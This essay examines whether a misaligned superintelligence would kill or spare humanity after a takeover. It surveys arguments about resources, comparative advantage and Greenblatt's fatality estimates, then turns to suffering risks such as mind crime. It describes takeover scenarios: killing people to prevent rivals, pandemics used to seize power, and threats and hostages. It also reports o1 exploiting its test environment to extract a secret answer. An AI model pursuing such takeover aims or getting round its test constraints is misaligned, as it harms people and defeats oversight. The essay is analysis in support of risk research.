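An indifferent optimiser wants neither to hurt people nor to protect them. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI could kill you without hating you, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Such an AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, without bothering with robot armies or blackmail. People would die unless the goal took account of the effect on them.

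### Atoms, sunlight and rivals

Nate Soares developed the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* He assumes that the AI can achieve its goal better with more resources and doesn't care at all about people or any other creature that can feel.

Such an AI could burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields only about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. But an early boost might let the AI launch its space probes sooner and so reach a few galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range as the universe expanded.

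The AI could also kill people indirectly. The Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all the sun's light, or took the sun apart for fuel.

Finally, people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might compete with the first. Soares thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to monitor them forever while they looked for ways to evade it. Killing them for this reason would be a means to the AI's goal, whereas freezing them would be a side effect.

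A common objection is that the AI could leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more energy than the biosphere. Soares answers that it can take both the sun and the biosphere, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. Others point out that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares says this is because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell steeply after the invention of the car, and many of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes them.

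An AI that liked people might keep them for the same reason, but the argument covers only AIs that are completely indifferent to people. Soares told commenters several times that he was only explaining what such an AI would do, and that the claim that AIs will be indifferent would need a separate argument.

One commenter doubted that nanotechnology could ever be efficient enough to make people worth dismantling. If that's right, it weakens the argument about atoms but not the one about sunlight, which requires only engineering on a huge scale. Another objected that Soares writes as if a single AI would control the world. Someone replied that several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. The constant fighting among European colonial powers didn't save the people they conquered.

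### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In the discussion of Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he objected that Soares had poorly explained why the figure should be as high as 50% and not 1%. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

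The main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, would be delay. Christiano expected pollution and waste heat from very rapid industrial growth to ruin the climate well before a Dyson sphere could block the sun. To keep the Earth habitable, the AI would have to build a little more slowly, and he guessed this would delay it by about a month rather than a year. Guarding against a rival would also take few resources. He thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion by using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for every living person would need few resources compared with keeping the people themselves alive.

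Sparing people would take so small a share of an optimiser's resources that even a faint preference about them could decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and societies spend much more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers and honouring gods that hardly anyone believes in. But a faint preference for people to die could just as easily lead the optimiser to kill them. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because fine-tuning experiments show that language models can become hostile to people.

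Christiano thinks conflict is a more likely cause of mass death than indifference. If powerful AIs were at war, a delay of a few days would hardly matter to their society as a whole but might make one side lose, so neither side could risk the delay of being careful with people. A weaker AI might kill large numbers of people while seizing power, or carry out threats to make people give in. An AI might also have a specific goal that is incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth itself into a data centre.

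Soares replied that he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead, which would keep any fight over resources short. He also said he wasn't confident that people would be denied a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo. He hadn't thought much about it, because he cared mainly about the far greater future that humanity would lose. A participant objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die. If an AI left people one solar system, they would survive but lose almost everything else they might have had.

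### When a tiny share is four galaxies

There are about 4 billion galaxies within reach, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that expects people to survive an AI takeover. A billionth of them is four galaxies. If a typical galaxy has 100 billion stars, even a trillionth of the total is 400 million stars. Whether an AI would pay that much for humanity depends on how its goal combines people's survival with everything else it wants. Two simple possibilities are

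U = G + k × H

U = ln G + w × H

Here *G* is the number of galaxies the AI gets to use, and *H* is 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers *k* and *w* measure how much the AI cares about humanity. Suppose the AI must give up four of its 4 billion galaxies to spare people. With the first goal, it spares them only if *k* is greater than 4, so it would let everyone die even if it valued humanity as much as three galaxies. With the second, giving up that billionth of its galaxies lowers ln *G* by about a billionth, so the AI spares people if *w* is greater than a billionth.

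Christiano's argument works for an AI that gives each of its concerns some share of its resources, as many people do with their time and money. It fails for an AI like a paperclip maximiser with a slight fondness for people, which would spare them only if that fondness outweighed its desire for four galaxies' worth of paperclips. Nobody knows which kind of AI training would produce, though one with a mix of motives seems more likely to resemble the first.

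### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* to rebut the idea that people will be safe because the solar system is so large. He asks what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The share of the sun's output that the Earth intercepts is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

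πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

Here *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the sun, both in metres. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky points out that being able to afford $77 easily doesn't mean Arnault will send it to you. Even if he handed out $77 at random until his money ran out, he could do so only about 2.2 billion times, and he could spend the money on many more things than that.

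Yudkowsky uses the Arnault analogy to claim only that being rich doesn't make someone pay for a thing he doesn't want, which is consistent with Arnault giving money away. If an AI did want people alive, it would need very little of the sun's energy to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about 2 × 10^−15 of the sun's output. The same fraction of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent, though growing food would take much more energy than the bodies use.

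Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore largely agree that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources, but disagree about whether an AI would want to do it at all. Rich people do sometimes pay for unusual things. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentioned that Jeff Bezos had engines from the Apollo 11 rocket raised from the ocean floor for a museum, but noted that other people don't get to choose which unusual things he pays for.

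An AI with modest goals might use a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the sunlight alone. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for one. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. He also thinks that training on hard problems teaches persistence. In one hacking test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a flaw in the computer system running the test, launched a new copy of the program and made it print the secret answer. This is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because o1 needed only the answer. Yudkowsky adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a more energetic one to do its work.

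### Whether people could pay their way

An AI might spare people because it could profit from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs.

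| Country | Work without trade | Work with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Sylvania has a comparative advantage in hotdogs, because it gives up fewer buns than Freedonia does for each hotdog it makes. People would similarly have a comparative advantage in something, however capable AI became. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will keep living on their land. It doesn't compare what they produce with what Freedonia could produce if it took the land.

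Suppose that the land and sunlight needed to keep a man alive would earn an AI 100 units of whatever it wants, while the most useful work he can do for it is worth 5. The AI would gain more by taking these resources than by trading with him, so his comparative advantage wouldn't protect him. Even an AI that never stole anything might not pay him enough to live on. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, the theory shows how to divide work to produce the most, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will be enough to live on.

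*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to the assumption in Ricardo's model that either side can refuse to trade and support itself, which horses could never do. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, he might still have assigned the Portuguese to the work they did best, but they would no longer have been sure to benefit. So a superintelligence might force people to work rather than trade with them, even if they could do more with some sunlight than it could. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people who already have some other protection, but does not protect people who have none.

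Some economists and philosophers are more hopeful. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that wants resources and can either trade with people or steal from them. The AI trades if people can credibly punish theft. If they can't, it takes some but not all of what they make, and people can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only what they need to survive. They do much worse if they also have no way to leave. The threat to produce less works only if the AI wants the products of human labour, so it doesn't protect people from an AI that wants their land more.

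Great differences in power don't always rule out cooperation. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning pipes and crevices, according to AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that humans could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. But that reason lasts only until someone finds a cheaper way to pollinate them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would soon have something better than people for nearly every purpose. In chess, a human working with an AI already plays worse than the AI alone. If the AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that differed more from one another than people do and used less energy. People might be useful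 to an AI for a while, particularly before it had enough robots, but their usefulness seems unlikely to protect them for long.

### Caring a little

If people can't make themselves useful enough, their survival depends on whether the AI cares about them at least slightly. Soares thinks that giving a superintelligence even a tiny, lasting concern for people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He worries that the AI would care about a slightly wrong idea of human welfare, not that it would care too little.

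*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how an AI's slight concern for people could go wrong. The AI's other preferences might distort that concern. Just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that was fond of people might want to alter them. Its idea of "free people getting what they want" might also differ from ours. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. Their best guess is that AIs won't come to care about everything mentioned in their training text. They suspect that picking up concerns this way is peculiarly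 human.

An AI might also be satisfied with a substitute for humans. A child who wants a dog may be happy with a toy one, and an AI that likes human conversation might prefer a program that converses better. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans, but he wouldn't count replacing us with an improved copy as sparing us.

Christiano thinks the relevant kind of concern is more natural than this. People care a little about what actual cows want, not just about having cow-shaped things around, and he is confident that humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on weaker creatures. He sees no strong reason to expect a million times less kindness from AIs, which learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating people well. Humans are only one example of an intelligent species, but he considers one example better evidence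 than a guess about all possible minds. A kind person who finds that others hate her help will usually try something else, and she can know that they don't want to die without knowing their deepest wishes.

Soares doubted humans would be so restrained. He expected that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted. He also thought people could ruin themselves if an AI gave them power before they had the wisdom to use it. Still, the exchange moved him somewhat toward thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

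The case for human survival in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also depends on AIs being trained on human data. Most of us wouldn't let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if we could save it safely and with very few resources, and an AI might learn a similar attitude towards humans. The essay also argues that people wouldn't be treated like farm animals, because a mature superintelligence would have no use for humans. They would live well on modest resources but would never regain control of their future.

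One commenter called this a fragile balance, because an AI that cared slightly less would let people die out and one that cared slightly more would share power. Another cited humanity's treatment of indigenous peoples and endangered species. The essay's defence is that the species in danger today are mostly those that take a lot of resources to preserve, while a superintelligence would need very little of its resources to preserve people. But its argument gives more reason to expect humanity to survive than to expect the people now alive to survive. An AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible could let everyone die, keep some genetic data and the contents of the internet, and recreate the human race when convenient.

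Competition among AIs might also weaken any slight concern they had for people. If many AIs were copying themselves and fighting over resources, those that used none of them on people might spread faster. An AI with long-term aims could put off helping people until it had won, but that would be too late for those who needed help during the fighting.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and that on average about 50% of the people alive would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. By extinction he means that the takeover causes everyone's death within 300 years. He counts changing someone against their will into a very different person as death, but not copying a willing person's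 mind into a computer.

The largest of the three causes of death Greenblatt considers is industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive. They might care about people, or expect a reward from someone who does, such as aliens they meet later. He also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

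There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, so the probability that people would be safe from industrial expansion is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. Greenblatt then allows for a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than slightly, which reduces the 20% to about 15% and raises the probability of safety to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises it a little further. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

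A slight motive to spare people could fail because the AI was impatient. If it valued each year 5% less than the one before, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of what it wanted, which is roughly 4 million times as much as a billionth. The motive could also fail because rival AIs were racing to expand, or because the AI never got round to such a minor priority. Even if the motive did keep people alive, it might not save the Earth. An AI could keep people in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, since that would take fewer resources than preserving the planet.

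The takeover itself could also kill people. AIs might use a pandemic to seize or secure power, and failed attempts could be deadly too, though an AI might want to keep human allies for a time. A smaller danger is that AIs would want people dead, perhaps because training had left them with strange preferences about humans.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
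| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction come to 15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%), or about 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. Treating the three causes as independent gives nearly the same figure, about 36%. Expected deaths are therefore

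0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity.

### Objections to the estimates

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that the AI has a slight motive to spare people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* put that chance at 15% at most. He gave about 1% to the AI acquiring concern for people in training, because developers who could instil the right kind of concern would probably have prevented the takeover. He gave another 1% to bargains with humans in other branches of reality and 5% to 10% to dealings with aliens. Replacing 85% with 15% and keeping the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning the same raises the chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity from about 25% to nearly 90%. Greenblatt later raised his own estimate of that chance to about 35%.

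His estimate for the takeover itself may also be too low. He was partly persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. But coup leaders generally want a population to rule and foreign countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. Greenblatt replies that an AI could build its power gradually, in which case killing many people early would only make the outcome less certain and might provoke stronger resistance.

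Another critic argues that an average of 50% is misleading because a death toll near 50% is unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Once hospitals, power grids and armies had failed, little would be left to limit the killing. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average, mainly because he thinks most successful takeovers would leave almost nobody alive.

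This is a reasonable objection to scenarios in which an AI kills billions by accident and then leaves the survivors alone. It is weaker if the AI is already so powerful that resistance can't threaten it, because exterminating the survivors would then gain it almost nothing.

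## Whether an indifferent optimiser would cause suffering as a by-product

An AI that killed everyone would also end human suffering, and if it destroyed the rest of the biosphere, it would end the suffering of animals too. But it might then build factories, spacecraft and computers around many stars, and some of what it built might be able to suffer. The argument that it would cause suffering in this way comes mainly from Gloor and Brian Tomasik. It has four premises:

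1. Artificial or simulated minds can suffer.
2. Some of the computations that help an optimiser reach its goal involve such minds.
3. An indifferent optimiser has no reason to avoid those computations.
4. The optimiser has so many resources that even a small share of them could contain a vast amount of suffering.

The premise about scale is easy to accept if the AI can spread to other stars. With 4 billion galaxies in reach, 100 billion stars in each and 10^25 minds around each star, there would be room for 4 × 10^45 minds at once. An AI that used one part in 10^20 of this capacity for minds in pain would run 4 × 10^25 of them, or about 5,000 trillion for every person alive today. But this scale matters only if programs can suffer and some of the useful ones do.

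### Whether software can suffer

Evolution has produced many animals that seem to feel pain. Gloor takes this as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also make it able to suffer. The evidence is weak partly because all these animals, unlike computer programs, have nervous systems made of living cells.

Tomasik argues that whether a system can suffer depends on how it processes information. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he uses the global workspace theory of consciousness as an example. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work on incoming sensations at the same time. They form coalitions that compete for attention, and the winning coalition broadcasts its message to the whole brain, which updates its memories and chooses what to do next. Being conscious of something consists in this broadcast. The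 cycle repeats about ten times a second, and a computer could carry out every step of it.

Stan Franklin, who helped build a program called IDA on these lines, thought it was conscious only in the sense of performing the same functions, not in the sense of having experiences. Tomasik thinks that distinction is confused. He accepts that his view has odd consequences, because a national news service also picks one story from many competitors and broadcasts it to people who then change what they do. He says he doesn't know whether news reporting is conscious. Someone who finds that idea absurd could conclude that consciousness requires more than broadcasting information.

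The stricter the requirements for suffering, the fewer programs will meet them by accident. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested that only a system with a particular kind of model of itself can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if he is right, suffering may be less common among the programs an AI runs. A program would also have to be in distress, not just conscious, which may make suffering rarer still. But this rarity is little protection if an AI runs an astronomical number of programs, unless something prevents suffering in all of them.

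Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which had just banned needlessly cruel treatment of its models, was highly uncertain whether they had moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. But Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs aren't conscious and don't suffer. Asking the models won't settle the matter, because developers can train a model to give either answer. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) warns that some sentient AIs might be designed to suppress their true desires. It adds that people who wrongly dismissed AIs as unfeeling could cause immense suffering by optimising the AIs' performance, for purposes as trivial as customer service. A company or a superintelligence could therefore cause this kind of harm through indifference.

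### Worker processes that feel pain

A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job, such as sorting a list. Reducing Suffering's *what are suffering subroutines* extends the word to any part of a larger system. Suffering subroutines are parts that might suffer, especially ones too simple to speak up for themselves. In an AI's empire, they might include the robots that build its factories, the virtual scientists that design its spacecraft and the smaller processes inside them.

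An AI might build workers that feel pain because pain is useful. Pain makes an animal pull back from a flame and remember to avoid the next one. Tomasik imagines robots building factories on unfamiliar planets, where their designer can't plan every movement in advance. If they avoid danger in roughly the way animals do, they might feel something like fear or stress when things go wrong. Unlike an animal, a well-designed robot would sacrifice itself for the AI's goal, so the AI might switch off the robot's fear of injury. The robot could still feel distress when it failed at its task.

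Sotala and Gloor suggest that such workers might have few good feelings to make up for the bad ones. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as when fear makes an animal flee. Positive emotions, in her account, encourage play and exploration, which build skills, strength and friendships. An AI that ran everything centrally would need workers to respond correctly to trouble, but might have no use for workers who built up resources of their own.

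Rewards could motivate behaviour as well as punishments, however. Tomasik imagines an AI that sets several teams of virtual researchers to work on string theory and gives more computing power to whichever team makes the most progress. Each discovery could bring a researcher a little extra pleasure or a brief relief from constant discomfort. The philosopher David Pearce calls the pleasant version "gradients of bliss". The two designs could produce identical behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann's point about adding a constant to every reward implies. A humane designer would choose the pleasant version, but an indifferent AI would choose whichever needed fewer resources, and if both needed the same, it might use whichever it found first.

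The same uncertainty arises in a world of competing digital workers that no single AI controls. Bostrom pointed out that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects software copies of human brains to work most of the time but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his prediction requires economic pressure to favour well-being, and that he gives no reason to expect a good future if it doesn't.

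Nobody knows how to count the interests of much simpler processes. Suppose 20 programs each write a pattern to the same part of a hard disk in turn. If each program's interest is in its own pattern lasting, 19 of them are frustrated by the end, but if it is only in the disk holding some pattern, all 20 are satisfied. Tomasik is undecided about how much such processes matter. If they matter a great deal, even a paradise might be full of suffering, because simulating a happy human brain involves many competing processes that the happy person is unaware of. He thinks a human utopia could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories would.

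### Whether cheaper processes would replace feeling ones

Paperclip factories might contain very few minds. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik observes that an AI would need flexible intelligence to set up a factory on each new planet, but that the factory might then run on fixed routines. The factory would have no predators, hunger or quarrels. With nanotechnology, the AI might not need anything we would recognise as a factory.

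Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued in 2016 that a superintelligence might do away with consciousness because it was inefficient. People need conscious attention mainly for new tasks. They can drive a familiar road by unconscious habit, and almost every task might be familiar to a superintelligence. Tomasik doubts some of the details but sympathises with the general idea. He expects that a few intelligent robots would still watch over the factories, and that the AI would devote at least a few planets' worth of computing power to science, strategy and preparing for aliens.

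A related objection in Tomasik's dialogue is that animals may feel because they compete with one another, whereas all the parts of an AI serve one goal, so an orderly design could avoid the waste of competition. Tomasik answers that parts of the human brain may compete even though they belong to one person, and that programmers still find evolutionary methods useful. The objector also suggests that mathematics might replace trial and error altogether, but Tomasik finds it hard to imagine solving messy, real-world problems without computing the details.

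Evolution is therefore evidence for both sides. It shows that feeling minds can do difficult work, and perhaps that they are fairly easy to find, but not that they are the best way to do the work. An engineer, unlike natural selection, can start from scratch, which is why aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The replacement objection is strongest for routine production in the distant future, when an AI has had time to perfect its designs. It is weaker early on, when the AI faces new problems and may copy methods that already work.

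An AI might also use robots that suffer because designing painless ones would take too long. Sotala and Gloor apply this even to an AI that aims to maximise happiness. They cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10^14 potential lives. An AI that took the estimate literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend time on a kinder design.

An AI with only a weak concern about suffering may not give up enough resources to avoid causing it. Gloor suggests that an AI devoted to running happy simulations might be able to prevent most of the suffering it would otherwise cause as a means to that goal, perhaps by giving up less than 15% of those simulations. That share is modest, but it is far larger than the billionth of its resources that Christiano thought an AI would need to use to spare humanity. If using painless workers took 1% of an AI's resources,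 and its satisfaction grew with the logarithm of those resources, it would need to give the workers' welfare a weight of about 0.01, which is 10 million times the weight that would lead it to spare humanity. An AI might also care only about humans, in which case that concern would not protect its workers.

### Simulated people and simulated evolution

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. As a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out, the victims are virtual beings rather than people in the outside world.

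An AI might create people unintentionally while trying to predict how a government would respond to an offer, or how a crowd would behave in a panic. A model detailed enough to answer such questions might be a person, even if it didn't closely resemble any particular human. There could also be more models than there are humans. If an AI considered a thousand possible versions of each of 8 billion people, it would create 8 trillion models.

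An AI might also simulate evolution to learn how common alien civilisations are, what they value and why we see none of them. Simulating the history of life on many imaginary planets could help to answer these questions, but it could also reproduce hundreds of millions of years of starvation, disease and being eaten alive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide notes that the detail that makes a simulation accurate could also make its inhabitants able to feel. Removing their pain would take extra work and might distort the results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that experiments to find out which computations are conscious could also inadvertently create millions of suffering beings.

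Physical limits constrain how detailed a simulation can be. Tomasik points out that simulating the folding of a single protein takes a supercomputer with vastly more atoms than the protein, and runs far more slowly than the real thing. Better methods would help, but he doubts that anyone could simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than the planet. If he is right, an AI that used a billion planets as computers could simulate at most about a billion worlds in full. It would probably use rougher simulations and save the detail for what interested it most.

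A rough simulation of an ecosystem might record only that the number of rabbits fell by a tenth, without simulating any individual rabbits that could suffer. An efficient model of a person might use probabilities for how people usually react, without simulating any one person's thoughts. However, Tomasik cites the scientist Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which the only way to find out what some systems will do is to work through every step. If brains and ecosystems are like this, an AI that needed accurate answers would have to run detailed simulations, perhaps a great many.

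Simulations also become less useful as the AI learns from them. Suppose it wants to know what share of planets produce intelligent life, and the true answer is 1%. After simulating 10,000 planets, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points. Reducing the error to 0.01 points takes a million simulated planets, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. An AI with other uses for its computers would soon stop. One participant in the reading group thought that an AI with good values would stop as soon as it was mature enough to see that it was doing wrong, and that the harm might then be small compared with the good it went on to do. An indifferent AI would stop only when it had a better use for its computers, so the amount of suffering depends partly on what else it could do with them.

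### Paperclip maximisers and paperclip protectors

Gloor concludes from this that an AI with a more modest goal could cause more suffering. A paperclip maximiser can use all available matter to make paperclips, so each computer it builds for research or defence means fewer paperclips. A "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, needs almost nothing for the paperclip itself. It can use the rest of the universe for guards, forecasts and simulations of anyone who might one day threaten the paperclip.

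A simple model shows how large the difference might be. An AI controls *R* planets and uses *x* of them for research, planning and defence, which give it a chance of x / (x + 1) of succeeding. A paperclip maximiser turns the other planets into paperclips, so it chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

(R − x) × x / (x + 1)

The maximiser's best choice is x = √(R + 1) − 1. With 100 million planets, it uses about 10,000 for research, planning and defence and turns the rest into paperclips. A protector gains nothing from more paperclips, so it uses all 100 million planets to raise its chance of success, x / (x + 1). If the same share of each system's computation for research, planning and defence involved suffering, the protector would cause about 10,000 times as much as the maximiser.

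The protector in this model also has to be extreme, because its last planet improves its chance of success by only about one part in 10^16. If running one more computer carried even that much risk to the paperclip, or if the AI had a very slight preference for leaving things alone, it would stop much earlier. Gloor adds that protectors might be easy to bargain with, since they give up so little by helping others. They might then spend their spare resources on other AIs' paperclips.

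He thought that an AI devoted to its own reward signal would usually resemble a paperclip protector, because once it had seized the signal and set it to the maximum, it would have nothing left to do except guard it. This led him to suggest in 2016 that people worried about suffering might focus on systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning widely, but a system trained with rewards may pursue something other than reward.

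Gloor's argument conflicts with one of Tomasik's suggestions. Tomasik thinks it would be much better to lose control of an AI that minimises something, such as cancer, than one that maximises something, partly because a minimiser would have no reason to enlarge the universe if that were possible. But an AI that had eliminated cancer would have few other uses for its resources, so by Gloor's reasoning it might use them to run endless simulations of how cancer could return. Who is right may depend more on how an AI treats tiny probabilities than on whether it maximises or minimises.

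### What slavery and factory farming suggest

People have often caused suffering on a huge scale while pursuing something else. European traders shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery, mainly to profit from their labour. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide says that farmers killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. Few farmers wanted the animals to suffer, but crowded sheds produced cheap meat, and buyers gave little thought to how the animals lived.

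The writer Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, is more hopeful because he thinks people are usually "not evil, just lazy" and will drop a cruel method when a kinder one becomes easier. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for factory farming if it became cheap enough. West concedes that efficiency could also increase suffering, for example by leading to game worlds full of characters that can feel.

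Both histories differ from the case of an indifferent AI. Some people campaigned against slavery even while it was profitable, whereas there might be nobody in an AI's empire with the power or the wish to do so, which makes the AI more dangerous. But farmers also have to use animals that had already evolved to feel pain, while an AI would design its own workers and could make protein without raising chickens. Farming is therefore a closer comparison for simulations of evolution, which may need creatures like real animals to be accurate, than for factory robots.

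### People alive today

Most of this suffering would happen to minds that don't exist yet, and the total for people now alive would be much smaller. If an AI tormented all 8 billion of us for a century, it would cause 8 × 10^11 years of suffering. 10^16 tormented minds around a single star would endure 12,500 times as much in one year. Tormenting everyone alive would be far worse for them than a quick death, but it would probably not be an s-risk as Sotala and Gloor define it unless it went on for an extremely long time or the AI made copies of its victims.

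An indifferent optimiser could cause suffering by experimenting on people. Tomasik mentions that an AI might take samples, save specimens and conduct laboratory experiments before destroying life on Earth. Living people would be a convenient source of information, because they already exist and behave exactly as people do. Scientists have experimented on people without their consent. They now give many laboratory animals painkillers, partly because they or the public care about the animals, but an indifferent AI would use anaesthetic only if it made the experiment easier.

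Still, an AI wouldn't need to experiment on everyone. A sample of a few thousand people gives a good estimate of how people in general behave, and a powerful AI might learn most of what it needed from books, videos and brain scans. Experiments on people are also slow, since a human lifetime lasts decades however fast the AI can think. Once humans could no longer affect its plans, it would have much less reason to study them. So experiments would probably harm a small share of humanity for a limited time, though nobody has estimated how many people or how long.

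An AI might also keep people alive without caring how they lived. It could use them as workers until it had enough robots, or keep some in storage in case they became useful. An AI with a badly formed concern for human survival could do something similar, though it wouldn't be entirely indifferent. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. An AI that merely kept people alive in shelters might therefore leave them worse off than if they had died.

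But people often cope better than others expect. Sotala and Gloor also describe research that found people in the slums of Calcutta were less satisfied with their lives than richer people, but more satisfied than an outsider might guess. One mother who had lost two daughters still took joy in her son and her marriage. People in an AI's shelters might find similar comforts if it let them keep their families and some control over their days. Survival in poor conditions could range from tolerable to worse than death.

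The AI might also simulate people who are now alive. While humans still had power, it could have good reason to model particular presidents, generals or engineers. It would have less reason to model everyone else individually. It would almost never produce a copy of a particular person by chance, because there are far more possible human minds than any computer could run.

### War, threats and spite

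If several powerful AIs exist, they might hurt other minds while fighting one another. Gloor imagines AIs from different civilisations meeting in space. They could agree to share what they had found, or they might go to war where their territories met. If one of them had filled its worlds with happy beings, an attack to seize its territory could injure or kill vast numbers of them, causing suffering as a side effect.

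Threats are harder to classify because the suffering is deliberate. An AI that wanted something from a rival that cared about suffering might create minds and torment them, or threaten to. This would still be by-product harm, because the torment is only a means. The AI could also use living people as hostages, particularly if the rival was an AI that humans had taught to value people.

A threat to cause suffering works only on someone who cares about suffering, so that concern can create a reason to cause it. Sotala and Gloor warn that giving an AI a simple backup goal of reducing suffering could backfire in a world with other superintelligences, because those superintelligences could create large amounts of suffering to control it. The threatening AI would have to convince its rival that the minds it threatened to harm could feel. That might be difficult, though a cautious rival might give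 in even if it wasn't sure.

Carrying out a threat usually leaves both sides worse off, so a clever AI might be expected never to do it. But committing to a threat can pay even when carrying it out doesn't. Suppose the threat has a 90% chance of gaining resources worth 100, and a 10% chance of failing, in which case the AI spends 20 on torment to keep its word. Its expected gain is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88

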